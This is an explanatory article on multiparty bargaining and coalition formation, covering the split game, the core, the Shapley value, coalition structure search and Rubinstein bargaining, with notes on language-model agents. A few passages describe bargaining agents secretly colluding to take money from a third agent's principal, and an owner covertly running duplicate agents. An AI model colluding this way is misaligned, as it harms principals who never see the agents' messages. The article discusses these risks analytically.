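# Bargaining and coalition formation among many AI agents and other parties

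## What changes when more than two parties bargain

Multiparty bargaining is negotiation among three or more parties whose interests partly agree and partly conflict. A party is any person, organisation, state or computer program that bargains for an interest. Parties that agree to act together form a coalition. Researchers study which coalitions form, how their members divide the gain, and what happens to everyone outside. Mathematicians and economists have studied these questions since the 1940s, mostly for firms, voters and governments, and computer scientists later studied them for software. AI systems now negotiate in ordinary language, sometimes for a person and sometimes on instructions that don't represent any person's interest.

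Ray (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Coalition Formation*, counts customs unions, cartels and environmental treaties among the groups that such a theory should explain. Countries in a customs union agree to set their tariffs together but make no such agreement with countries in other unions. Ray and Vohra (2013), in *Coalition Formation*, define a coalition as a group whose members coordinate with one another and pursue their own group's interests in dealings with everyone else. The same mix of cooperation and self-interest appears when department heads divide a budget or a family argues over who will take over the business.

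### Splitting 100 dollars among three

A small game shows most of the difficulty. Three parties, A, B and C, can share 100 dollars if any two of them agree on how to divide it. Those two can give the third party some of the money or none, and the third can't veto the division. If no two agree, all three get nothing. Each party wants as much money as possible, and anyone can make a new offer at any time until a deal is final.

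Suppose that A and B settle on 50 each. C has nothing to lose and bids for B, which leaves A with nothing, so A bids for C, and so on:

| Offer | A | B | C | Who gains by the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B agree | 50 | 50 | 0 | |
| C bids for B | 0 | 60 | 40 | B by 10, C by 40 |
| A bids for C | 45 | 0 | 55 | A by 45, C by 15 |
| B bids for A | 50 | 50 | 0 | A by 5, B by 50 |

After three counteroffers the parties are back where they began, although every change left both of the parties who agreed to it better off.

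However the three parties divide the 100 dollars, some pair can do better by dropping the third party. Each party belongs to two pairs, so the three pairs' totals add up to 200, and at least one pair must hold 66.67 or less. That pair could take the full 100 by itself and have at least 33.33 more to share. Even if the three split the money equally, any two of them could go from 33.33 each to 50 each. Game theorists say that this game has an empty core, the core being the set of divisions that no coalition could improve on for all its members by leaving. The course notes in Saylor Academy's *Multi-Party Negotiation and Power* teach management students the practical version, that whichever two parties pair up, the one left out can offer a better deal.

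Tremewan and Vanberg (2015), in *The dynamics of coalition formation*, turned the game into a laboratory task in which no agreement is final. The task pays a small amount each second while at least two of the three players are selecting the same division on their screens. Any player can select another division at any moment, so a pair's agreement lasts only while both players keep selecting it.

An even split between two players is better protected against desertion than a lopsided one, because the deserted player can win over the third player and still keep its original share. If A, B and C hold 50/50/0 and B deserts to C, B wants more than 50, so C must accept less than 50. A can then match C's share and still keep at least 50, which leaves B with nothing. If the split is 70/30/0 instead, B can offer C 60 and keep 40. A would have to give C at least 60 to win it over, which would leave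 A with at most 40, down from 70.

The threat works only on a party that looks ahead. B may turn down the 60 if it foresees what follows, but will take it if it doesn't. Ray treats such foresight as central to any account of how groups form, and quotes the game theorists Robert Aumann and Roger Myerson, who describe a careful player asking of each new link, "Where will it all lead?" How far ahead real parties look is an empirical question that the rules of the game don't settle, and much of the disagreement between theories of coalitions comes from their different assumptions about it.

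### What the third party adds

The split game is mixed-motive: the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. All three want some agreement, because without one they get nothing, but each wants a different one. Two parties competing for a fixed prize that one of them must win, like chess players, have nothing to cooperate about. With three parties, any two can have a common interest in taking money from the third, even when the total is fixed. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) identify mixed-motive settings as those where trust, deception and commitment become problems, and expect much research on AI cooperation to stay with the easier case of pure common interest.

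When A and B bargain alone, they receive the 100 dollars only if both agree. Either can hold out for more, and neither can go elsewhere. Once C joins, any two parties can split the money, so no single party can block a deal. Each now has to choose a partner and risks being excluded. A party that insists on 60 will be left out, because its partner would get at most 40, while the other two could agree on 50 each. A party that asks for only 30 is attractive to both the others and can use their competing offers to raise its share. If C is that party, it can take A's offer of 30 to B, who offers 40, and then take B's offer back to A. The bidding should slow down near 50, since beyond that point A and B do better by agreeing with each other. Saylor Academy's notes describe coalitions as a way for individually weaker parties to gain power, and this kind of bidding is one way they do so.

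When three parties bargain, two of them can also make a deal in secret from the third. While all three openly discuss an equal split, B and C may agree by private message to take half each and leave A nothing, and A may find out too late to make a competing offer.

Every party's fallback also changes as others make deals. The disagreement point is what each party gets if there is no deal. Someone selling a bicycle who already has a firm offer of 80 dollars has a disagreement point of 80 and will not accept 70 from the next caller. In the split game, the three-way disagreement point is zero for everyone, but what A gets if its talks with B break down depends on C. While C is free, A can hope for about 50 from a deal with C. Once C has signed with B, A's fallback is zero, even though A has done nothing. The Harvard Program on Negotiation's *What Is Multiparty Negotiation?* lists shifting fallbacks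 among the main difficulties of many-party talks, along with coalitions and managing the process. It advises negotiators in large groups to estimate the likely alliances, because they will seldom be able to work out everyone's alternatives.

Bargaining quickly becomes harder to manage as parties are added. Three parties make three pairs, while ten make 45 pairs and 1,013 possible groups of two or more. More than 170 countries, which make over 14,000 pairs, negotiated the 2016 Kigali Amendment to cut the use of a family of climate-warming refrigerant gases. According to a guide from the Harvard Program on Negotiation, the talks took seven years and ended with richer countries freezing production earlier and developing countries getting more time. In the same guide, the program notes that more parties also bring more differences in priorities, which make trades possible.

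Research was slow to move beyond two parties. In *Simmel's Treatise on the Triad (1908)*, Nooteboom (2006) revisited the sociologist Georg Simmel's century-old work on groups of three and observed that most studies of relations between firms were still about pairs.

Coalitions also affect people outside them. In the split game outsiders only lose, but in other cases they can gain, and these effects can decide whether a coalition survives. Ray works through a case with three identical firms that may form a cartel. Together the three earn 36, or 12 each. If one firm leaves and the other two stay together, the lone firm and the pair each earn 16, so leaving looks profitable. But the two remaining firms get only 8 each, and if they separate as well, all three compete and earn 9 each. So they separate, and the firm that left gets 9 instead of 12. A firm that foresees this stays in the cartel.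 The customers, who have no part in the bargaining, pay a higher price. This is collusion, which means cooperation at the expense of people the setting is meant to protect.

Ray's companion example has the opposite result. Three parties each contribute to something they all enjoy, such as cleaner air, and the cost of contributing rises steeply. Under his payoff formula, each party gets about 2.67 if all act separately and 3.46 if all cooperate. If only two cooperate, they get 2.89 each and the third gets 3.50, because it enjoys their extra effort without matching it. A party therefore does best by standing aside while the other two cooperate, and those two will not punish it by splitting up, since their payoffs would fall from 2.89 to 2.67. Side payments cannot solve this if every party can leave, because keeping all three in would take about 3.50 each, or about 10.49 in total, and full cooperation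 produces only 10.39.

The difficulty disappears with two parties. The same formula gives each party 1.67 if they act separately and 1.89 if they cooperate, and a party that refuses to cooperate has no other cooperating parties to free-ride on. Ray and Vohra state the general result that two parties who know everything relevant and can make binding agreements will cooperate fully whenever that is better for both than acting alone. Under the same conditions, three or more parties may settle for less than they could have had, even though nothing prevents them from signing the better deal. This is a substantial exception to the view, which many economists had adopted from Ronald Coase, that free bargaining under these conditions always captures all the available gains.

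### Promises and talk

Whether any of these deals lasts depends on how it is enforced. An agreement is binding if something other than the parties' goodwill enforces it. A contract to deliver 500 chairs is binding if a court will make the seller pay for failing to deliver. If two shopkeepers merely agree not to undercut each other, their agreement is non-binding, and either can break it the next day. If A and B can sign a binding deal for 50/50/0, C's offer of 60 comes too late once they have signed, so the parties must compete before the signing. If A and B can't bind themselves, C's offer stays open until the game ends.

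Parties often lose because they cannot bind themselves. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a driver who wants to cross several lanes of heavy traffic. The driver in the next lane would gladly let him through if he kept moving across, but not if he then stayed in front. Both would gain if the first driver could credibly promise to keep moving, but he has no way to do so. Dafoe and colleagues see the same problem on a far larger scale in pandemics, when governments come under great pressure to break agreements to share supplies.

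Ray's theory assumes that parties can make binding agreements at no cost and that all of them have the relevant information, though he says he does not believe either assumption holds in general. He argues that reaching an agreement and keeping it are separate questions, and that the first is hard enough to deserve study on its own. Separating them seems fair for a treaty or a merger, where lawyers take over once the principals agree. It is riskier for two programs exchanging offers, which may have no court to enforce a deal and no future dealings to give them a reason to keep it.

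Cheap talk consists of messages that don't directly affect anyone's payoff and commit nobody. If B tells A "I will stay with you whatever C offers" in a game without contracts, that is cheap talk. Such messages can still be useful. When a phone call drops and one caller texts "I'll ring you back", the other believes it, because neither would gain from a lie. When the parties' interests partly conflict, the listener has to work out whether the speaker would say the same thing if it were false. A third party makes this harder, because B can promise loyalty to both A and C at the same time.

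### Programs that bargain

An agent here is a program that chooses its own actions. The simplest bargaining agents follow rules a programmer wrote, such as lowering the asking price by two dollars every hour. A language-model agent chooses its actions with a large language model, which developers train on large amounts of text to produce plausible continuations, then train further to follow instructions. Other software gives the model a goal, the messages received so far and a list of possible actions, such as sending an offer or making a payment. The model writes its next step as text, and the software carries it out and returns the result to the model for the following step.

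Developers can also train an agent to bargain through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which actions that earn reward become more likely. In the split game, the reward could be the dollars the agent receives. An agent that starts with random offers would, over many thousands of rounds, make more of the offers that earned money. Developers commonly supply its opponents through self-play, in which the agent plays copies of itself that improve as it does. Self-play is cheap and needs no human partners, but the agent can become very good at bargaining with its copies and still do badly with strangers who have different habits.

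Many agents bargain on behalf of a person or organisation, called the principal. If a woman tells an agent to buy a used laptop for no more than 600 dollars, she is the principal, and she bears the cost if the agent reveals her limit to the seller or settles too early. Other agents have no principal. For example, a researcher might tell three copies of a model to play A, B and C and to collect as many dollars as they can, and no one outside the game gains or loses money from the outcome. The difference matters when agents form coalitions. If two agents arrange to share 100 dollars at the expense of a third, they change only the scores in the researcher's game, but in a real market they take money from the third agent's principal, who may never see the agents' messages.

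These situations now arise outside the laboratory. Agents already buy and sell for people, work alongside other agents and human staff, and negotiate with agents that belong to other owners. Dafoe and colleagues warned in 2020, before most of this had happened, that the skills that let agents cooperate would also help them exclude and coerce others. An owner can run a second copy of an agent under another name at almost no cost, a possibility that classical theorists had little reason to consider. If one owner secretly controls both A and B, two of the three parties agree before the bargaining starts, so that owner already has the whole 100 dollars when C makes an offer.

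## 1944 to 1999: which coalitions form and how they divide the gain

For every division in the split game, some pair can do better by agreeing on a different one, so a theory of coalitions can't simply predict the division that nobody would upset. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proposed the first general way around this problem in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Later theorists gave different answers, but most started from the same description of the game.

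### What each coalition can secure

That description is the characteristic function, a rule v(S) that gives the total value each possible coalition S can secure by itself. For the split game it reads:

v(A) = v(B) = v(C) = 0

v(AB) = v(AC) = v(BC) = v(ABC) = 100

The function doesn't specify who makes offers or in what order. It also requires that members of a coalition can divide its value however they like, which is possible with money but not with a shared office.

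Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared divisions two at a time. One division dominates another if some coalition can secure it without outside help and every member of that coalition gets more from it. For example, 0/60/40 dominates 50/50/0, because B and C both gain and need nothing from A. A set of divisions is a stable set if no division in it dominates another and every division outside it is dominated by at least one inside it.

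The three even two-way splits, 50/50/0, 50/0/50 and 0/50/50, form a stable set for the split game. A change from one of them to another benefits only one party, and one party alone can secure nothing, so none of the three dominates another. In any other division, at least two parties have less than 50. Those two would both gain by splitting the 100 dollars evenly, so one of the three even splits dominates that division. For example, 0/50/50 dominates 60/40/0.

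C can still upset 50/50/0 by offering B more than 50. The even splits are stable only in the sense that another even split, here 50/0/50, can overturn any deal that upsets one of them.

The stable set doesn't determine which pair forms, and the split game has infinitely many other stable sets. For example, all the divisions that give C exactly 10 dollars and split the other 90 between A and B together form a stable set, including the division that gives A 90 and B nothing. Von Neumann and Morgenstern regarded each stable set as a standard of behaviour that a society might adopt, such as a custom of paying C 10 dollars. The same construction works for any fixed amount below 50 and for any of the three parties. Since at least one party always has less than 50, every division of the money belongs to some stable set, so no observed division could count against the theory. In the late 1960s, William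 Lucas constructed a game with ten parties that has no stable set.

### The core and when it is empty

The core, which is empty in the split game, is a stricter idea. Francis Edgeworth used a version of it for trade in 1881, and Donald Gillies and Lloyd Shapley gave it its modern form in the 1950s. Written as inequalities, its conditions also show how far short the 100 dollars fall. If a, b and c are the three shares, no pair can gain by leaving only if

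a + b ≥ 100

a + c ≥ 100

b + c ≥ 100

Adding the three lines counts each share twice and gives 2(a + b + c) ≥ 300, so the shares must total at least 150. If all three together could earn exactly 150, the core would contain only one division, 50 each. If they could earn 180, it would contain many, such as 60 each or 80/50/50.

Olga Bondareva in 1963 and Shapley in 1967 independently found a test that works for any characteristic function. Suppose each party has one working day to divide among the coalitions it belongs to, and a coalition that runs for half a day earns half its value. The core contains at least one division exactly when no such timetable earns more than the grand coalition could earn by working all day. Write w(S) for the fraction of the day that coalition S runs and N for the grand coalition. The Bondareva-Shapley condition is then

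Σ w(S) × v(S) ≤ v(N)

for every choice of non-negative weights under which the coalitions containing any given party run for exactly one day in total. In the split game each pair can run for half a day, which earns 3 × ½ × 100 = 150. That is more than 100, so the game fails the test.

### Average contributions and voting power

In 1953 Shapley approached the problem from another side and asked what taking part in a game is worth to each party. The Shapley value pays each party its average contribution over all orders in which the parties could join. For n parties, party i receives

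Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that doesn't contain i, and s is the number of parties in S. The second bracket is what i adds by joining S. The first is the fraction of all joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Three parties can join in six orders. In the split game, the party that joins second always adds 100 and the others add nothing. Each party is second in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of 33.33. This value makes more sense as an estimate made before anyone knows which pair will form. If all three pairs are equally likely and each splits evenly, every party gets 33.33 on average. The equal three-way division would be a poor forecast of the final deal, because any pair would abandon it.

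Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four axioms. It pays out the whole value of the grand coalition, pays the same to any two parties that add equal amounts to every coalition, and pays nothing to a party that never adds anything. The fourth axiom, additivity, says that if the parties play two games, each party's payment for both together equals the sum of its payments for each. Additivity is the hardest to defend as a description of bargaining, because parties that negotiate two matters at once often trade one against the other. The formula also takes the list of parties as given, so a party may be able to raise its total payment by joining under several names.

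A party's voting power can differ greatly from its share of seats. Suppose a parliament has 100 seats, of which A has 49, B has 48 and C has 3, and any majority can divide a budget of 100. Any two parties have the 51 votes they need, so this is the split game again, and each party has a Shapley value of 33.33. If one seat moves from B to A, B and C together have only 50 votes, so every majority needs A. A then adds 100 in the four of the six joining orders where it isn't first, which gives it a value of 66.67. B and C each add 100 in only one order and get 16.67. Moving one seat has doubled A's value and halved C's, although C still has 3 seats.

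The core of this second parliament contains only 100/0/0. If C received anything, A and B would have less than 100 between them and could do better without C, and the same argument rules out a share for B. This reasoning fits if B and C underbid each other to join A. It is less convincing if B and C can promise each other not to join A for less than 40, because A gets nothing without one of them. The calculation doesn't account for such a pact because B and C together have a value of zero.

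David Schmeidler's nucleolus, from 1969, always picks exactly one division. A coalition's excess is what it could secure by leaving minus what its members get under a given division. The nucleolus makes the largest excess as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. When the core is not empty, the nucleolus lies in it. In the split game, the nucleolus gives 33.33 each. Every pair then has an excess of 33.33, and any unequal division would give some pair a larger one.

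| | 49, 48 and 3 seats | 50, 47 and 3 seats |
|---|---|---|
| Core | empty | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| Shapley value | 33.33 each | 66.67 / 16.67 / 16.67 |
| Nucleolus | 33.33 each | 100 / 0 / 0 |

### Two predictions about governments

Political scientists have tested ideas of this kind on coalition governments, whose members and division of ministries are on public record. In *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), William Riker predicted that winners would take in no more partners than they needed, because every extra partner wants a share of a fixed prize. A minimal winning coalition is one that would lose its majority if any member left. In the parliament of 49, 48 and 3, every pair is a minimal winning coalition, but the coalition of all three isn't.

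A year earlier the sociologist William Gamson had proposed that partners expect shares in proportion to the resources they bring. Applied to governments, this became Gamson's law: a party that supplies 40 percent of a coalition's seats gets about 40 percent of its ministries. Together the two ideas predict that B and C will form a coalition, leaving A, the largest party, in opposition. B would get 94 percent of the ministries with C (48 of 51 seats) but 49 percent with A (48 of 97). C would get 5.9 percent with B and 5.8 percent with A.

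Riker's prediction has done badly. In twelve Western democracies, 74 of the 207 governments formed between the Second World War and 1973 lacked a majority. Improta (2023) tested the prediction on about 700 cabinets in 20 Western European countries since 1945 and found fewer minimal winning coalitions than oversized ones, which include parties the majority doesn't need. The gap was widest in times of economic turbulence.

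One likely reason is that parties care about policy as well as office. A party may let a minority govern if it likes what that government will do. Crombez (1994) built a model with policy positions in *Minority Governments, Minimal Winning Coalitions and Surplus Majorities in Parliamentary Systems*. In this model, as the largest party grows and moves towards the centre, the government changes from an oversized majority to a minimal winning coalition and then to a minority government.

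Gamson's law has held up much better, though bargaining theory gives reasons to expect otherwise. If C's 3 seats are as useful to B as A's 49, C should be able to demand far more than 6 percent. Models in which one party makes the first offer also predict a bonus for that party. Rasch and colleagues (2023) note that the data have instead consistently shown a strong link between seats and ministries, with a deviation in favour of smaller parties. Some of that deviation may arise because a ministry can't be split, so a party due 6 percent of ten ministries gets either none or one, which is 10 percent.

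Cutler and colleagues (2016), in *Cabinet formation and portfolio distribution in European multi party systems*, jointly modelled which parties enter government and how they divide the ministries. Bargaining models helped predict which parties entered, but those parties still divided the ministries according to a norm of proportionality. That would explain why C settles for so little, though it leaves open where the norm comes from and whether parties without a shared history would follow it.

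The norm may also be looser than it seemed. Martin and Vanberg (2026), in *Refining Gamson*, point out that one party's share can grow only if another's shrinks. They reanalysed 308 governments in 16 democracies by comparing the ratios between parties' shares. The difference between 6 and 12 percent looks small on a chart of all parties, but it doubles a small party's share. Measured by ratios, governments divided ministries less proportionally than earlier work had suggested, the division varied more from case to case, and small parties often had the advantage.

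### When parties care who is in the group

Sometimes parties have no money to divide and care only about who else is in their coalition. Such a situation is called a hedonic game. Jacques Drèze and Joseph Greenberg drew attention to it in 1980, and Anna Bogomolnaia and Matthew Jackson developed the theory in 2002. Each party ranks the coalitions it could belong to and is indifferent to how the parties outside its coalition are grouped. An outcome, called a coalition structure, puts every party in exactly one coalition, and a coalition may have a single member.

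A structure is Nash-stable if no single party would rather be alone or in another coalition, whether or not that coalition's members would accept it. It is individually stable if no party can gain by moving to a coalition whose existing members would all accept it. It is core-stable if no set of parties would all rather form a coalition of their own than stay where they are.

Suppose A and B most like working as a pair, and C wants to join them but they don't want C. The structure with A and B together and C alone isn't Nash-stable, because C would rather join them. It is individually stable, because A and B would refuse C, and core-stable, because A and B already have the coalition they like best.

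Some games have no stable structure of any kind. Imagine three consultants who can share small offices. Each likes having one companion better than working alone, and working alone better than crowding three into a room. A prefers B to C as a companion, B prefers C to A, and C prefers A to B. The three can divide up in five ways, and each of them breaks down:

| Structure | What happens next |
|---|---|
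| All alone | A joins B |
| A and B together, C alone | B joins C |
| B and C together, A alone | C joins A |
| A and C together, B alone | A joins B |
| All three together | Anyone leaves to work alone |

In this example, a party always welcomes another that joins it, so every structure fails individual stability as well as Nash stability. Every structure also fails core stability, because each newly formed pair, or the party that leaves to be alone, prefers its new arrangement to the old one. The cycle resembles the one in the split game, although the parties cannot pay each other.

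A Nash-stable structure, in which no party gains by moving alone, always exists if each party's satisfaction is the sum of the scores it gives the others in its coalition, and any two parties give each other the same score. When a party gains 5 points by moving, the parties it joins and leaves also gain a combined 5 points, so the total rises by 10. The total can't rise forever because there are only finitely many structures, so the moves must end at a Nash-stable one. A larger group may still want to break away together, and the core can be empty even in these games.

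### Searching for the best structure

Computer scientists took up a more practical problem, how to divide agents into teams so that the teams' total value is as large as possible. If merging teams never lowers their total value, putting all the agents in one team, the grand coalition, is always optimal. Sandholm, Larson and colleagues (1999), in *Coalition structure generation with worst case guarantees*, pointed out that merging often does lower it, because larger groups need more communication, take longer to plan or risk antitrust penalties. Finding the best division then requires comparing different ways of dividing the agents, called coalition structures.

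The number of possible coalition structures grows very fast as parties are added. Three parties have five structures. A fourth party can join any coalition in one of those structures or stay alone. This gives two new structures from the grand coalition, three from each of the three structures with a pair, and four from the one in which everyone is alone, for a total of 15. Ten parties have 115,975 structures, and 15 parties have about 1.38 billion.

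Sandholm and colleagues showed that searching only some of the ways to divide n parties into coalitions can guarantee a result within a known factor of the best possible, if no coalition has a negative value. Their method first examines the grand coalition and every division into two groups, 2ⁿ⁻¹ structures in all. Every possible coalition appears in at least one of these, so the best structure found is worth at least as much as the most valuable single coalition. The best possible structure contains at most n coalitions, so it is worth at most n times as much as the best one found.

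For ten parties, this search checks 512 structures, or 0.44 percent of the total, and for 15 parties it checks 0.0012 percent. Sandholm and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee anything by checking fewer structures, because it would miss some coalition that might be worth more than all the rest. The guarantee is modest. If each of ten parties is worth 1 alone and every larger group is worth nothing, the search finds a structure worth 1, although the best is worth 10.

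Also examining the structure in which every party is alone cuts the possible shortfall from a factor of n to about n/2. The worst remaining case is then a set of valuable pairs, and n parties can form at most n/2 pairs. Further searching reduces the possible shortfall more slowly. Rahwan and colleagues later worked out the smallest search needed for every other guarantee in *Minimum Search to Establish Worst-Case Guarantees in Coalition Structure Generation*.

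When all the coalition values are available, dynamic programming finds the exact optimum without listing every structure. The method works up from small groups and records the best way to divide each one. Suppose A and B are worth 20 each alone and C is worth 30, while AB is worth 60, AC 40, BC 45 and all three together 85. A and B do best together, at 60, while A and C, like B and C, do best apart, at 50. For the full group, the method compares 85 with three sums: 60 + 30, 50 + 20 and 50 + 20. The best is 90, with A and B together and C alone.

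The number of steps grows as 3ⁿ, because each party can be in one part of a split, in the other part, or outside the group being split. For 15 parties, that is about 14 million steps, compared with 1.38 billion possible coalition structures. But the input alone is large, since n parties have 2ⁿ − 1 coalition values, which is more than a billion for 30 parties.

Sandholm and colleagues proved that finding the best structure is NP-complete even when the input is shorter because it lists only some coalitions and all others are worth zero. Anyone can check a proposed answer to an NP-complete problem quickly, but nobody knows a quick way to find one in every case, and a quick method for one such problem would solve them all. The proof translates a problem already known to be NP-complete, which asks whether a list of groups contains k groups, no two of which share a member. If each listed group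 is treated as a coalition worth 1, a structure worth k or more exists exactly when the list contains k such groups.

### What recent results change

In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which says that solving the logic problem 3-SAT takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Many proofs that other problems are hard assume ETH. Lance Fortnow explains that their conclusions have lost their support but may still be true (*The Exponential Time Refutation*, Computational Complexity, 2026). He adds that the new 3-SAT algorithm offers nothing new for many other hard problems, because translating them into 3-SAT makes them too large. Szeider calculated that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input that could fit in a computer (*OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*).

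The 1999 results don't depend on that hypothesis. The minimum of 2ⁿ⁻¹ structures follows from counting alone, and the NP-completeness proof does not assume the hypothesis either. Whether NP-complete problems can be solved quickly is still unknown; this is the P versus NP question.

Stoian (2026), in *Truly Sub-3^n Min-Sum Subset Convolution and Join Ordering*, found a way to compute the best split of every subset of a collection in an expected time of about 2.9987ⁿ, slightly faster than 3ⁿ. Stoian applied it to database queries and doesn't discuss coalitions. But the calculation has the same form as the dynamic program for coalition structures, with a minimum in place of a maximum, so the improvement should carry over when the values are whole numbers. It would make little practical difference, because for 22 parties 2.9987ⁿ is only about 1 percent smaller than 3ⁿ, and the method's overhead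 would add far more time than that saves.

Programs have become faster in practice by avoiding unnecessary work. Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace-Focused Search Method for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation*, group structures by the sizes of their coalitions. With four agents, a search can reach every structure of sizes 2, 1 and 1 by splitting the four into two pairs and then splitting one pair, so it never needs to split a group of three. Their program works out in advance which sizes to split, runs several such searches in parallel and drops any class that can't contain a better structure than the best found so far. Even without dropping classes, it solved problems with 22 agents in 7.9 seconds, while two earlier dynamic programs took 19.8 and 24.7 seconds. Its worst-case time still grows as 3ⁿ, where n is the number of agents.

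Larger groups are manageable if many parties are interchangeable. Aziz and de Keijzer (2011), in *Complexity of coalition structure generation*, gave a method whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of parties when the number of types of party is fixed and known. With 50 identical buyers and 50 identical sellers, a coalition's value depends only on how many of each it contains, so there are 2,600 cases to consider instead of about 10³⁰. *Near-Optimal Coalition Structures in Polynomial Time* (2025) gives fast methods that very probably come close to the optimum, but only if the coalition values follow a particular random pattern.

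In other settings, even one coalition's value is hard to compute. *Cooperative Integer Programming Games* (2026) studies coalitions that must choose among indivisible options, such as which jobs to accept with limited capacity. In these games, deciding whether some coalition structure reaches a target value is NP-complete even with a single party.

### What these theories take for granted

Almost all of this work assumes that someone knows what every coalition is worth. Twenty-two parties can form more than four million coalitions, many of which have never worked together, and the parties who know most about a coalition's value have reasons to misreport it. The characteristic function also requires that a coalition's value not depend on what outsiders do. Ray's cartel and clean-air examples violate this requirement, because how well a firm or country does after leaving depends on whether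 the others stay together.

The theories also assume that an agreement holds once the parties have made it. A search program may find that the total is highest when A and B work together and C works alone, but this doesn't settle how A and B divide their 60, or whether either would leave for a better offer from C. Sandholm and colleagues treat forming coalitions, planning their work and dividing the proceeds as separate activities, but acknowledge that each affects the others. They also propose a way to share the search among self-interested agents, each of which would otherwise look for coalition structures that favour itself. The method works only if the agents make no side deals, and Sandholm and colleagues concede that a designer may be unable to prevent them.

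Most of these theories also describe an outcome without the steps that lead to it. The three even splits may be the reasonable results of the split game, but A still has to decide whether to approach B or C, how much to offer, and whether to wait for an offer instead.

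## 1950 to 2010: bargaining as a sequence of offers

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) studied bargaining between two parties, where nobody has to choose a partner. He asked how much each party should expect to gain if both are rational and equally skilled. He described every possible deal by its utility to each party, a number that measures how strongly the party prefers that outcome, including when the outcome is a gamble.

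Nash then set conditions for a solution. No other deal may be better for both parties. If their positions are interchangeable, they must gain equally. Removing deals that they would not have chosen anyway must not change the result, and neither must measuring one party's utility on a different scale. Only one rule meets all these conditions, which is to choose the deal that maximises

(uA − qA) × (uB − qB)

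where uA and uB are the parties' utilities from the deal and qA and qB are their utilities at the disagreement point. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 dollars, each values money at face value, and A will have 20 dollars if the talks fail. The product (a − 20) × (100 − a) is largest when A's share a is 60. A gets its 20 plus half of the remaining 80.

The gains need not be equal when the parties have no money to even them out. In Nash's example, Bill trades Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. By their own valuations, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60. If Bill also gave Jack his box, Jack would gain 1 more and Bill 4 less, and the product would fall to 48.

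The rule extends to any number of parties by multiplying all their gains. In the split game, this gives each party 33.33, a division any pair would abandon. The formula uses only what the parties get if everyone agrees and what they get if nobody does, so it gives the same answer whether A and B can earn 90 dollars or nothing without C. It suits cases where smaller groups can achieve nothing, such as three heirs who must all sign before they can sell a house.

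In *Bargaining and Value*, Hart and Mas-Colell again accounted for subgroups, using an explicit procedure. A randomly chosen party proposes a division, which takes effect only if everyone accepts it. If anyone refuses, there is a small chance that the proposer drops out for good and the others continue without it. The procedure leads to Nash's solution when subgroups can achieve nothing on their own, and to the Shapley value when the parties can divide money freely. The split game still ends close to 33.33 each, but only because no pair can leave when it wants to.

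### Two parties taking turns

Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, modelled the offers themselves. A proposes a division of 100 dollars, and B accepts or refuses. If B refuses, B makes a proposal in the next round, and the two keep taking turns with no time limit. Each round of delay multiplies the value of a deal by a discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1. If d is 0.9, 50 dollars next round is worth 45 now.

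Rubinstein looked for a subgame-perfect equilibrium in order to rule out threats that a party would not carry out. In such an equilibrium, each party's plan is its best course from every point in the bargaining onwards, including points that nobody expected to reach. Without this requirement, any split would seem possible. For example, B could announce that it will refuse anything below 80, and if A believed this, A could do no better than offer 80. Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements I*, explains why A shouldn't believe it. If A offers 79, B can refuse and get 80 a round later, but that is worth only 72 to B now, so B would do better to accept 79.

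Only one split then remains. Let x be the proposer's share. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer and gets x in the next round, which is worth dx now. The proposer must therefore give up dx and keeps x = 100 − dx, so

x = 100 / (1 + d)

With d = 0.9, the proposer gets 52.63 and the responder 47.37. If the parties' discount factors differ and A proposes first, A gets

100 × (1 − dB) / (1 − dA × dB)

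A gets 71.43 if its discount factor is 0.9 and B's is 0.8, but only 35.71 if the two are reversed, so patience matters far more than moving first.

This derivation assumes that a proposer always gets the same amount. Avner Shaked and John Sutton found a short proof without that assumption. Suppose both players have the same discount factor d, and let M be the most that a proposer can get in any subgame-perfect equilibrium and m the least. A responder can't get more than dM by waiting and will accept anything above that, so m is at least 100 − dM. A responder can always get at least dm by waiting, so M is at most 100 − dm. Together, these bounds imply that M − m is at most d × (M − m). Since d is less than 1, M and m must be equal.

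As the time between offers shrinks, d approaches 1 and the split approaches Nash's. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) shows that the comparison depends on how talks would end without a deal. If talks might collapse by accident and leave A with 20 dollars, A gets 60, as under Nash's rule. If A can instead refuse an offer and leave with 20, the 20 makes no difference, because A would rather keep bargaining for about 50. An outside offer of 60 would raise A's share to 60.

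They also point out that the equilibrium may not be unique even with only two parties. If the parties divide one dollar in whole cents and d is above 0.99, waiting a round costs less than a cent. B can then credibly threaten to refuse 79 cents when it expects 80, and every split is an equilibrium again.

### Three parties who must all agree

With three parties, bargaining doesn't have a unique outcome even when money is perfectly divisible. Sutton (1986), in *Non-Cooperative Bargaining Theory*, reported an example by Shaked in which A, B and C take turns to propose and all three must accept. If d is at least one half, every division of the 100 dollars can result from a subgame-perfect equilibrium, even one that gives the first proposer nothing.

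The strategies that Binmore and colleagues set out depend on the division that everyone currently expects. Each party proposes that division and accepts any proposal that gives it at least d times its expected share. If a proposer asks for more than its expected share, it leaves less than 100 dollars for the other two, so at least one of them would get less than 50. Everyone then expects that party to receive the whole 100.

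Suppose d is 0.9 and everyone expects 10/10/80. A proposes first and asks for 30/60/10. C is the responder offered less than 50, so everyone now expects 0/0/100. C refuses the 10, because 100 next round is worth 90 now. B proposes next and offers 0/0/100. If B tried 0/40/60 to keep something for itself, everyone would switch to expecting 100 for A, A would refuse, and B would still get nothing. Asking for 30 therefore loses A the 10 dollars it expected, so A does best to propose 10/10/80 at the start.

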